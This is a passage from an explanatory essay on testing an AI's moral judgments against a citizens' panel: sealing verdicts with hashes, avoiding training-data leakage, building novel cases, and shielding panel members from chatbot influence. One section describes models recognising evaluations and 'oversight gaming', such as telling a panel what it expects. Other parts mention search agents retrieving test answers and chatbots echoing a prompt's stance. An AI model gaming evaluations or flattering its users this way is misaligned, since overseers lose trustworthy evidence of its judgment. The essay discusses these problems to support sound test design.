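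These models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same yes-or-no verdict on both versions in at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. But ten pairs is a very small sample, and paraphrasing is one of the milder changes. The study did not show that the newer models' verdicts would stay the same if the point of view or the placement of the instructions changed.

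### Stable but wrong

A model can also be consistent for bad reasons, such as favoring one answer regardless of the case. Llama-3-8B, the smallest of the five models in the medical audit, never changed its answer between runs, but it answered "no" five times out of six.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, show that training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgment. They extracted 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, write competing arguments about each. The model then judged its own arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded it for the winners. They hoped that learning to argue better would also make the model judge better.

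The training made the model more decisive. On ambiguous dilemmas from another benchmark, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts, down from 14.3%. But when the researchers presented everyday conflicts from each side in turn, the model still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

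A simpler remedy had a similar drawback. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, cut the order effect to 2.1%, and the model took the narrator's side less often. But it then accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts. Organisers who tune a prompt until the verdicts stop changing may make the AI more dependent on how they describe the case. They should settle the prompt on practice cases and not change it afterwards.

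### Turning many runs into one verdict

Suppose the AI answers "not permissible" in 70% of runs. A single run gives the minority answer 30% of the time, and the majority of three runs gives it about 22% of the time. With 25 runs, that chance falls to about 2%. But 25 runs of one wording would miss the larger effects in the table. For the island case, the organisers might write five versions of the story, list the answers in both orders, and run each of the ten combinations ten times.

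The versions have to describe the same case. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists emotional salience and the framing of outcomes among the features that alter people's moral judgments, so a version that dwells on the two families' grief may be a different question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model write their variants and two people check 100 of them. Both checkers thought all 100 kept the central conflict.

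Before the first run, the organisers also have to write down a rule for combining the 100 answers. For example, they might count the most common answer as the verdict if at least 80 runs agree, and otherwise record "no stable verdict". If 74 answers are "not permissible", the AI then has no stable verdict on the island case, even though most of its answers agree with the islanders. A threshold of 70 would have produced a match. Neither threshold is obviously right, so the organisers should not choose one after seeing the panel's vote.

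The file should also contain the AI's stated confidence, which the organisers may later score, but it should not replace repeated runs. In the medical audit, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a median confidence of 0.95 but changed its answer on six of the 60 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a median of 0.75 and never changed an answer. Confidence and consistency are separate measures, because a model may give the same answer every time while reporting some doubt.

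The file should also include the AI's reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the models' reasons in seven of the cases where all five had said no, and the main justifications differed materially in two. If the AI and the islanders both reject the deal, the organisers will want to know whether the AI based its verdict on the families or on the charity's reputation.

Finally, the AI should list the facts that would change its answer, and the new answer each would produce. One entry might be that the deal would become permissible if the two families already knew about the pollution. If a witness then tells the panel that the families do know, the organisers can attribute a disagreement to the facts and cite a record from before the vote. They should limit the list to perhaps three facts, since a list of twenty would explain away almost any result.

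### Judging and predicting

When the organisers ask an AI whether it is right for the charity to take the money, it may instead predict what the 24 islanders on the panel will conclude. Its answers would then often match the panel's, but this would show only that it can predict what islanders will conclude.

Early research on machine morality did not always distinguish predicting people's moral judgments from making moral judgments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers first asked whether models could predict human moral judgments. The best-known attempt, Delphi, learned from 1.75 million judgments, most of them by educated American crowd workers. Critics objected partly because its developers presented it as a future source of moral judgment, when it represented the opinions in its data.

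The organisers should ask the AI what is right and what the panel will decide in separate conversations, and seal the answers in separate files. They should not mention a panel in the first conversation. In the second, they should describe the panel fully and ask for the expected split of votes as well as the result. The AI's estimate of how far reasonable people would disagree can go in the same file as the prediction.

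The most informative cases are those where the AI's own verdict differs from its prediction of the panel's. Suppose the AI judges the deal permissible but predicts that the islanders will reject it by 16 votes to 8. If they then reject it by 15 votes to 8, with one abstention, the organisers learn that the AI understood the islanders quite well and still disagreed with them. They can then concentrate on whose reasons are better.

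If the AI's own judgment never differs from its prediction of the panel's verdict, it may be predicting both times. It may also think that panels usually get things right, or treat the likely conclusion of careful people as evidence about what is right, which is sensible for a modest judge. To find out more, the organisers can ask the AI to predict the verdicts of several panels with different moral outlooks, then ask for its own judgment again with each panel mentioned in the prompt. The predictions ought to vary. If the judgment varies with them, even though the facts of the case are the same, the AI is probably telling each panel what it expects that panel to think.

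### Closing and opening the envelope

The organisers could give both files to a notary or a university archive, with instructions to release them after the vote. This is easy to understand, but everyone has to trust whoever holds the files. A *cryptographic hash* removes most of the need for trust. It is a short string that a public formula, such as SHA-256, computes from a file. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash.

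Before the panel meets, the organisers publish the hash somewhere that reliably records the date, and they keep the file secret. After the vote they release the file, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. If the two match, the file has not changed since the hash was published.

This simple version has a weakness when only a few answers are possible. Suppose the file contains only one of two verdicts and a whole-number rating from 0 to 10. There are 22 such files, and a curious panel member with a laptop could compute all 22 hashes in less than a second and see which one matches. The organisers prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before they compute the hash:

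published hash = H(random string + file)

Here H is the public formula and the plus sign means joining the two texts. If the random string has 128 binary digits, the panel member would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings for each possible file. Adding the AI's reasons to the file protects the verdict less reliably, because somebody who guesses the model and the prompt might be able to regenerate the same text. The organisers release the random string with the file and need a backup of both, since nobody can check the hash without them.

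A hash proves only that the file has not changed. A dishonest organiser could publish one hash for "permissible" and another for "not permissible", then reveal only the file that matched the panel's vote. A public register that lists every hash for the test, with a commitment to reveal every file, would expose this, as well as organisers who test fifty cases and report only the thirty that went well. A hash also doesn't show that the AI wrote the verdict. An outside party has to run the model or obtain the developer's own logs to establish that. The safest arrangement is probably to have an outsider run the model, publish the hash and deposit the files with an archive, so that the verdict can still be revealed if the organiser loses a laptop or is reluctant to release it.

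### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect seal only preserves what the AI answered under test conditions, and recent models often recognise those conditions. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the five models in the medical audit, often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

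According to the news site Forkast, the independent evaluator Apollo Research saw signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples from the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Apollo's conclusion that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes "verbalized metagaming", in which a model considers in its written reasoning how somebody will grade, reward or monitor it, from "oversight gaming", in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. An AI that suspected a comparison with a citizens' panel, and therefore gave the answer citizens would like, would be engaged in oversight gaming. The hash would confirm that nobody had tampered with its answer,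 but would not show that the AI had submitted a prediction instead of its own judgment.

The organisers can look for this in the model's written reasoning if the developer makes it available, but finding nothing is weak reassurance. Mowshowitz says that GPT-6 Astra was sometimes aware of an evaluation without saying so in its reasoning. A better check is to run the same prompt repeatedly, adding to half the runs a sentence saying that the organisers will compare the answer with a citizens' verdict, and to the other half a neutral sentence of the same length. If the answers in the first half are closer to the AI's own sealed prediction of the panel's verdict, the organisers have good reason to distrust its judgment on that case. If the two halves agree, the AI may be unaffected, or it may have suspected a test in both.

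Apollo and OpenAI were looking for misbehaviour in safety tests. A model's awareness of being tested may matter less when somebody asks for moral advice, as many ordinary users do, though a numbered case with an 11-point scale still looks like an exam. The organisers could also have the charity's director describe the situation in her own words and ask what to do. But the models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested blamed the narrator in 38% of dilemmas when the prompt required a verdict and in 9% when they received the story alone, so the AI's answers to the two versions may well differ for reasons unrelated to awareness.

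Before sealing, the organisers have to say which version counts as the official verdict. The director's version is closer to the advice a real charity would receive, but someone then has to decide what verdict it amounts to. When two people did this for a sample of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's responses, they agreed on 66% using the five categories, and on 89% when they only had to say whether the narrator was to blame.

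## Finding cases the AI has not seen

A hash can prove that the AI answered before the panel did, but not that it worked out the answer. If its training data contains the case and people's conclusions about it, the AI may repeat those conclusions. Researchers call this leakage or contamination. It makes a model look better at moral reasoning than it is. It also means that the AI and the panel share a source, the published discussion, so a match between them is weaker evidence.

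### Famous dilemmas and past assemblies

Philosophers have argued about trolley problems in print since the 1960s, and the public has voted on them too. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) lists the yes and no vote counts for a series of variants, including one in which the trolley is heading for five lobsters. A model trained on such a list can match the majority's answers without weighing anything.

Other kinds of case have the same weakness. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of fables, most models have probably been trained on both the stories and their morals. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 66 use a fixed set of cases, and only 14 use any cases from real life. A fixed set stays new only until a developer trains a model on it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* avoided trolley and lifeboat problems for this reason and used MoralChoice, whose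 dilemmas were new in 2023. By the time the paper appeared in March 2026, developers had had years to train models on those dilemmas, deliberately or not.

Questions from past assemblies are also poor tests. In 2023 a French citizens' convention voted by about three to one to allow some form of assisted dying, and the press reported the result widely. If an AI gave the same answer today, the match would show little, because the AI has very probably read about the vote. A new assembly on assisted dying would only partly help, because the AI could still repeat the French result and witnesses would probably cite it to the new members.

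### Surface and structure

The easiest way to make a familiar case new is to change the names and the setting, which gives it *surface novelty*. A case has *structural novelty* if its combination of morally relevant features is new.

The classic dilemmas listed in *MoralityGym* (2026) show that a case's story can be a poor guide to the moral question it raises. In the switch case, a bystander diverts a trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one. In the loop case, the side track leads back to the five, and only the one person's body stops the trolley. The two stories are almost identical, but in the loop case the death is the means of saving the five. In the transplant case, a surgeon kills a healthy man and gives his organs to five patients. This story has no trolley, but it raises the same question as the loop case, which is whether one may use a person's death to save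 others.

The test needs cases with a new structure, because a model that knows the usual answer to the transplant case can apply it to a disguised copy. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that rewording gives little protection. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded duplicates of problems from two programming benchmarks, and found duplicates of every problem in one benchmark and of 76% in the other. Developers use filters to remove test items from training data, but the best single filter removed only 6.5% of these duplicates.

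They also trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had not seen. With only four duplicates in every 10,000 training items, which they estimate is a realistic rate, accuracy on the unseen problems still rose by 10 or 11 points. These problems have right answers, so nobody can say how large the effect would be for moral cases. But the result is a good reason not to copy the format of a published ethics benchmark, even if every case is original.

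Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Organisers can similarly treat a new moral case as a copy if someone could answer it knowing only the standard answer to an old one.

### One case in three versions

Psychologists have used the Heinz dilemma for decades. Heinz's wife is dying, and a druggist has a drug that would save her, but he charges ten times what it costs him to make and refuses to let Heinz pay later. The question is whether Heinz may steal the drug.

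A disguised copy might be set on a remote sheep station, where a snake bites Marta's brother, who will die without antivenom. The only dose belongs to a tour company, which wants ten times what it paid and will not let Marta pay later. May Marta break into the company's store?

In a structurally new version, Marta runs that store. Thirty hikers are three days from the nearest road, and the company promised each of them that a dose would be waiting at the base. Her brother will survive without it but will probably lose his hand. A replacement arrives in four days. May she give him the dose?

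| | Heinz | Disguised copy | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the relative | Death | Death | Probable loss of a hand |
| Reason not to act | The owner's property rights | The owner's property rights | A promise to thirty hikers |
| Who decides | An outsider | An outsider | The person in charge of the dose |
| Who else may suffer | An owner who loses money | An owner who loses money | A hiker bitten in the next four days, who may die |

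Someone who had learned that a life matters more than a druggist's profit could answer the second version at once, but not the third. Philosophers have written plenty about promises, family loyalty and small risks to many people, so only the third version's combination of them is unusual. Organisers probably can't hope for more than that. The AI's sealed reasons help to show whether the change worked. If the AI objects to unfair pricing when explaining its verdict on the third version, it has probably answered the Heinz dilemma instead.

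### Events after the training cutoff

Developers usually announce a cutoff date for a model's training data, and organisers can take a case from later news. They can't check the date directly, because most leading developers do not release their training data (*Test of Time*, 2025). But they can turn off web search and ask the model about the event. If it describes the event correctly, either the stated cutoff is wrong or the developer has updated the model since. If it can't describe the event, that is only mildly reassuring, because a model may fail to recall something that still influences its answers.

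Cases in the news can also repeat older ones. A hospital that runs short of ventilators next year will face much the same question as hospitals did in 2020, and a model can reuse the old answers. Panel members may also have read many opinion columns on the subject before they arrive. An obscure local dispute is therefore a better source than a national scandal.

### Unpublished cases

*MORABLES* recommends writing entirely new stories and acknowledges that this costs more. Organisers could commission cases from nurses, social workers or novelists, or ask a hospital ethics committee for old cases with the identifying details changed.

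Researchers can check for leakage by giving the model the first half of a case and seeing whether its continuation contains details it could not have guessed. They can also ask the model whether it recognises the source. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) did this with posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o-mini first reworded each post, and the researchers then asked it three times whether the reworded version seemed to come from the forum. Only 7.2% of the posts went unrecognised all three times. Even these may not be free of leakage, because a model can fail to name the forum and still have learned how its members judge such conflicts.

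Neither check detects a new case that repeats the structure of a published one in different words. To find such cases, the organisers can ask a few moral philosophers which published case each new one most resembles and whether the same answer applies to both.

Keeping the cases secret is also difficult. A writer may polish a draft with a chatbot, and the chatbot's developer may keep the text. Once the organisers publish the results, the case is no longer new, so they need to hold back unused cases for testing later models.

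### Cases from a template

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early way to produce many cases. Its template varies three features: whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect of it, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the agent causes the harm or fails to prevent it. Each feature has two options, so each story has eight versions. GPT-4 filled in the details for 50 stories, which made 400 items. In one story, an architect called Noor can improve a park by closing it for a while, and in some versions the city will close it whatever she does.

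GPT-4 could not reliably tell a means from a side effect when it wrote both versions at once, so the researchers had it write them separately. Current models are probably better at this, but people still have to check that each item has the intended features. The organisers should also not use the model they are testing to write the items.

A template makes a case's structure explicit, so it is easy to look for a published case with the same combination of features. But psychologists had already studied all three features of this template at length, so even the new stories had familiar structures. A template with ten yes-or-no features would allow 1,024 combinations. Some would make no sense, but many would not match any published case.

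*MoReBench* (2025), the benchmark whose marking criteria Lazar questioned, used a looser method. It instructed a model to rewrite existing scenarios in 300 to 400 words, adding conflicting loyalties, time pressure and missing information while keeping the setting, the main relationships and the final question. These additions can change a case's structure, but a model that has seen the original may still give the answer that fits that version.

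### Familiar cases with one fact changed

Organisers can also change details of a case familiar to a model and see whether it still answers the original version. In 2025 Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, reported on a study that did this with well-known problems in medical ethics. In the usual version of one, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. The researchers stated in their version that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding a refusal. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes similar failures in clinical questions, such as GPT-4o considering a brain haemorrhage in a patient who had no brain.

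This method has a built-in leakage check. The organisers put both versions to the AI, and if it gives the same reasons for both, it is probably reciting a memorised answer. But the changed fact often settles the question, as it does when the parents consent, which leaves the panel nothing to deliberate about. The method is therefore more useful for screening an AI than for comparing it with a panel. It also becomes less useful over time, because later models can learn the altered versions too.

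### Models that search the web

Turning off web search prevents the AI from looking up the case, but organisers may want to leave it on to test the assistant as people use it. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of medical questions to AI agents that search the web before answering. Sometimes the agents found only pages about the test, but they also found the text of some questions, with or without the answers. One agent, Tongyi Deep Research, found answers online to nearly a quarter of the questions in an older exam set, and got about 95% of those questions right. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set.

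An agent taking a moral test might find the organisers' web page, a newspaper's account of the original dispute, or another panel's decision. Wang and colleagues recommend isolating the agent from pages that contain test material, publishing its searches for others to inspect, and keeping the test questions private. They detected leaked questions partly by measuring the longest run of text that a page shared with the question. This method would catch a copied case but would miss a discussion of Heinz that the agent found while working on Marta's case.

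### Old cases and new ones compared

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared models with people on published and new cases. They tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Each model had to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, recommend an action and identify what further information would help. Members of the public did the same, and the researchers chose the best of several public answers to each case. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 other people then picked the better of two answers on each of the five tasks.

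The 12 cases in the first experiment came from published work. They included the Heinz dilemma and three stories from the template project, which had already been public for some time. Four of the six models did significantly better than the public at identifying the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any task.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language. A moral philosopher then chose the best 12. The finished cases hide morally relevant details among irrelevant ones. In one, a cat rescue volunteer visits the home of someone who wants to adopt. Between details about the weather and barking dogs, the case mentions three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him.

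On these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and the other three models did about as well as the public. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features. No model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at noticing missing information. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

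The paper calls this a striking reversal, but it is moderate. If we convert the scores into head-to-head odds, Claude's list of features would beat the public's about 53% of the time on the published cases and 41% on the new ones. Claude had the largest deficit of the six.

Leakage may explain some of the change, but the new cases were also messier than the old ones. The researchers did not test tidy new cases or messy old ones, so they cannot separate the two effects. Most of the new cases also had familiar structures. In one, a dying grandmother asks her grandson to have her life support switched off, and in another, a woman's friend asks her to keep a betrayal secret. GPT-4o had also rewritten the cases it was tested on, which may have helped it.

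### The 2026 replies

Lazar co-wrote that paper and has since co-written two more optimistic ones. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gives the full analysis behind the MoReBench figures in his essay. For 100 of the cases, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote criteria that captured 89% of the philosophers' considerations, while GPT-5.4's criteria captured 88% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's captured 84%.

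Leaked criteria cannot explain most of this. The benchmark has been public only since October 2025, yet Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 86%. But if such a weak model does nearly as well as the best, a high score may mostly show that a model listed many standard considerations. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well at this task and still fail in messier settings, so their paper does not refute the earlier one.

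The other paper, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), directly disputes the 2025 result. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 cases, then added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. Eight models listed the relevant features with and without this noise: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. On software that scores how close two texts are in meaning, each model's lists with and without noise had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about.

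This is good evidence that clutter does not badly confuse these models. It is weaker evidence that they would notice one decisive fact, because the score is an average over the whole list. If nine of ten features have close counterparts, with a similarity of 0.85, and the decisive tenth has a poor one at 0.60, the average falls only to 0.825. The researchers also point out that a model that gave generic answers would look perfectly stable.

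The two experiments also made the task hard in different ways. The 2025 experiment removed morally loaded words from its cases, whereas the 2026 study favoured cases with clear moral vocabulary and added noise around it. A model could pick out the word "betrayed" from a page of irrelevant chat and still overlook a morally relevant detail described in neutral words, such as three thin children. The 2026 study had no human comparison either, so it cannot show whether people would have done better.

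None of the six models from the 2025 study appears in the 2026 papers. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are less than a year old, but their developers have already released stronger models. Giving the 2025 cases to the latest systems would not settle the dispute, because all 12 are printed in the paper's appendix and may be in the systems' training data. Somebody would have to write new cases of the same kind.

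### The cost of novelty

People may judge unfamiliar cases less reliably too. A panel member with firm views on promises and on family may have none about Marta's antivenom, and may rely on whichever detail she noticed last. When Fränken and colleagues asked 100 people to rate some of their generated cases, the features affected judgments less than in earlier research on standard dilemmas. One explanation they suggest is that readers filled gaps in the stories. A reader might assume, for example, that somebody else will renovate the park if Noor does not.

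New cases do not always make people disagree more. In the 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, the people who compared answers agreed with one another about as often on the new cases (73%) as on the published ones (72%). But they were judging answers rather than the cases, and few of those cases were strange.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of the trade-off. When the AI and the panel copied a common source in half of cases, their agreement meant an 84% chance of being right. Suppose that on a new case they copy nothing, but the panel is right only 60% of the time instead of 70%. If the AI is still right 80% of the time, the figure becomes

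(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.86

The new case is still slightly better. If its strangeness pushes the panel's reliability below about 57%, the familiar case becomes the better test.

Organisers should look for cases that combine ordinary elements in unusual ways, and avoid science fiction. They can first ask a few people to read each case and retell it. If half of them assume, for example, that the hikers in a case carry their own antivenom, the text needs another sentence saying whether they do.

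Familiar cases are also useful for comparison. If the AI matches the panel on nine of ten familiar cases but only six of ten new ones, it may have relied on known answers for the familiar cases, or the panel's verdicts on the new cases may have been noisier. Noise is the less likely explanation if parallel panels agree with one another as often on the new cases as on the familiar ones.

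## Keeping the panel free of AI influence

A new case protects the panel as well as the AI's side of the test. If nobody outside the organising team has seen the island case, no panel member can have asked a chatbot about it before arriving. This protection ends when the organisers hand out the case, because anyone can then enter it into a chatbot on their phone during a break.

If panel members consult a chatbot, four changed minds could decide the result. Suppose the islanders would have favoured taking the money by 12 votes to 11, with one abstention, but all 12 supporters asked a chatbot overnight and it objected to the deal. If a third of them switched sides, the panel would vote 15 to 8 against, as it did in the example. The AI being checked would then match a majority that a chatbot had created. This could happen even if the two were different models, since pairs of models in the medical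 ethics audit gave the same answer 79% of the time on average.

A third is a realistic figure for the share of people who change a moral verdict after reading an AI's argument against it. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan to judge two trolley dilemmas, then showed each person an argument from ChatGPT against the answer they had just given. Afterward, 32% changed their answer on the switch case and 37% on the footbridge case. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without reading an argument, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway.

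### AI in an ordinary assembly

AI is now used at almost every stage of a normal assembly, so organisers can't keep its influence out just by adding a rule about phones. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises a study by the German foundation and the OECD of 50 uses of AI in citizen participation in 22 countries. The study sorts these uses into nine kinds, including transcription, facilitation and moderation. The most widespread are machine translation, chatbots that help citizens find information, and "sense-making", which means finding patterns in large numbers of comments.

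Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, list 12 tasks that AI could take over. It could balance the membership and identify topics before the first meeting, then summarise the material, structure the arguments, check facts and monitor the tone of the discussion, and afterwards add up the members' opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) divides online deliberation into four stages (gathering input, reflection, exchange of arguments and synthesis) and describes uses for AI in all four, but stresses that the participants still reach the conclusions themselves. That may be enough for a democratic assembly but not for this test, because an AI that selects which arguments members read can influence their conclusion without stating one.

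Doing without this help might even make recruitment easier. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described some of the 12 tasks to 1,850 people in Germany, who were randomly told that either AI or humans would do them. Those told it would be AI were less willing to take part and expected a worse deliberation. The session was hypothetical, though, and they might have reacted differently to a real invitation.

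### Closing the routes

Members' own phones are the hardest source of AI influence to control, especially in an assembly that meets over several weekends. Organisers can give members less time to consult AI by handing out the case only on arrival and meeting on consecutive days. They should explain why AI is banned, since a member who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of dictionary may see no harm in using one. Members also need another way to get facts, and ordinary web search is unsuitable because search engines often put an AI-written answer above the links. The organisers could employ two researchers who work without AI and give every answer to the whole panel. An anonymous form at the end, with no penalty for admitting AI use, would show roughly how many members broke the rule.

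The briefing papers reach every member, so a slant in them does more damage than one member's lapse. In *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, Mowbray describes asking ChatGPT to write such papers. It summarised the ethical and legal issues in assisted dying helpfully, but it often cited sources that did not exist, included no personal stories, and tended to agree with the stance of the prompt. Newer models may invent fewer sources. The tendency to agree matters more here, because an author who privately favours the island deal could unintentionally get a paper that favours it too. The control is to have people write the papers from original documents, keep every draft, and ask a supporter and an opponent of the deal to check the final text.

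Organisers can't rely on spotting AI prose by reading it. In the experiments reported in *A moral Turing test* (2026), people tried to tell whether a human or a language model had written the justification for a choice. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time.

Witnesses may also have prepared with AI, so the organisers have to ask. Witnesses could fill in a declaration like the one in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), which says that AI was used to find earlier research, polish human-written drafts and help write analysis code, but not for core ideas or arguments. For this test, even using AI to search the literature is a problem, because the search may determine which arguments the witness knows about. It would be safer to give witnesses the case when they arrive, let them prepare on site with their own books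 and notes, and have panel members question them without a script. Even then, a toxicologist who has used AI at work for three years will bring some of its influence to the panel.

Facilitation and note-taking are easier to control, because the organisers choose the staff and the tools. *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?*, a September 2026 post by Consultation Guru, describes Dembrane, a product that records small-group conversations on participants' phones, identifies themes and can show people its analysis while they are still in the room. Members then discuss an AI's account of their discussion. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that AI could also coach members in expressing their views and draft group statements for a human facilitator to edit. An unaided panel needs human note-takers and members who write their own statements. The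 organisers can still record audio, provided nobody processes the recording with AI until after the vote.

AI could also influence the panel through the facilitators' training, which is easy to overlook. Rountree and Gastil, in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, propose that facilitators practise on simulated discussions. A facilitator who had rehearsed the island case this way would arrive expecting the arguments the AI had generated, and might steer the real panel towards them. Practising on an unrelated case would carry less risk.

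### Adopting a verdict or weighing its reasons

How much damage a leak does depends on how people respond to the AI. If they weigh its arguments and reject the bad ones, a panel that has heard a few of them is still using its own judgment, but if they simply adopt its verdict, the panel's vote is partly the AI's. Landes and colleagues at the University of Kent ran three studies in Britain to find out which people do.

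In the first, 189 people read advice on six everyday dilemmas, including the laptop promised to an uncle. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. On the 100-point scale, participants advised to put themselves first answered roughly 13 points closer to that option than those advised to put others first. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy than the AI, but crediting the advice to him made no significant difference to how far it moved them. Labelling a paragraph as AI-written would therefore be a poor way to protect a panel from its influence.

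In the third study, 663 participants answered a dilemma, read a recommendation to put themselves first, and answered again. Recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than those with none. A recommendation without reasons, lengthened only by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Absurd reasons, such as a warning that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200, moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI advice as long as it seems good enough.

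In *Justification optional*, the 2026 journal version of their study of the bridge dilemma, Krügel and colleagues report that giving reasons made no difference to the influence of advice attributed to a human adviser either. However, neither team has quite proved that people were deferring to the advice, because everybody already knows the main reason for selling a laptop to the highest bidder, and reading it again may add little.

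An experiment in Russia appears to show the opposite. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, divided 165 people into four groups of about 41 and gave them 18 trolley-type dilemmas. One group heard answers from six confederates posing as participants on a video call. Two groups heard answers from a synthetic voice they believed was an AI, which gave one group a sentence or two of justification and the other none. The fourth group heard no outside opinion. The answers given to the other three groups went against common moral norms on 12 of the dilemmas. By the researchers' measure, the AI that gave reasons produced about as much conformity as the human majority, and the AI without reasons produced 0.80 standard deviations less.

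That measure is hard to interpret. It is the average distance between a participant's ratings and a set of reference answers, and the paper treats a small distance as conformity. But the paper says the reference answers came from the group that had heard no other opinions. Taken literally, this would make a small distance a sign of independence and reverse the result. The researchers may have meant the opposite of that group's answers, but the paper does not explain this.

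If their reading is correct, the two teams' results can still be consistent. The Kent advice supported options that many people find tempting, so it seemed plausible even without reasons. The Russian AI gave unusual verdicts, and some participants who heard them without reasons said in interviews that the AI must be undertrained. Adding a sentence about a moral principle may have been enough to make the verdict seem considered.

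The Russian team also compared what people said aloud with what they wrote on a private form. In the human-majority group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with only 2.6% in the group whose AI gave reasons. The researchers infer that the human majority changed what people said, while the AI changed what they thought. The participants filled in the form straight after speaking, so the result doesn't show that the change lasted. But private ratings, which help to expose pressure from other members, may not filter out the influence of AI.

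Asking members whether AI had influenced them would not help much. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* describes an earlier experiment by Krügel's team in which 80% of participants said the statements they read had not influenced their answers, although their answers had shifted towards those statements. Most people in the third Kent study also denied being influenced.

### What "unaided" can mean now

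The hardest influence to remove is members' exposure to AI before they join the panel. CTV News reports that OpenAI passed one billion active users in 2026, roughly one person in eight worldwide, and other companies have many users too. At that rate, a randomly drawn panel of 24 would have about a 4% chance of containing no active user of OpenAI's models. In a rich country, the chance would be smaller. Even members who have never used a chatbot have read emails, articles and leaflets that AI helped to write.

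Experiments on lasting influence suggest that a short break from AI would not undo its effect on panel members. Lyu and colleagues had people discuss dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from rules or from consequences. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and 0.98 in their leaning towards consequences. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. If they kept shrinking at the same proportional rates, the first would fall to 0.1 about two months after the discussion and the second after about three and a half months. This forecast is uncertain because it rests on only two measurements of each gap. Teng and colleagues found no fading after two weeks. Their chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but they report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation.

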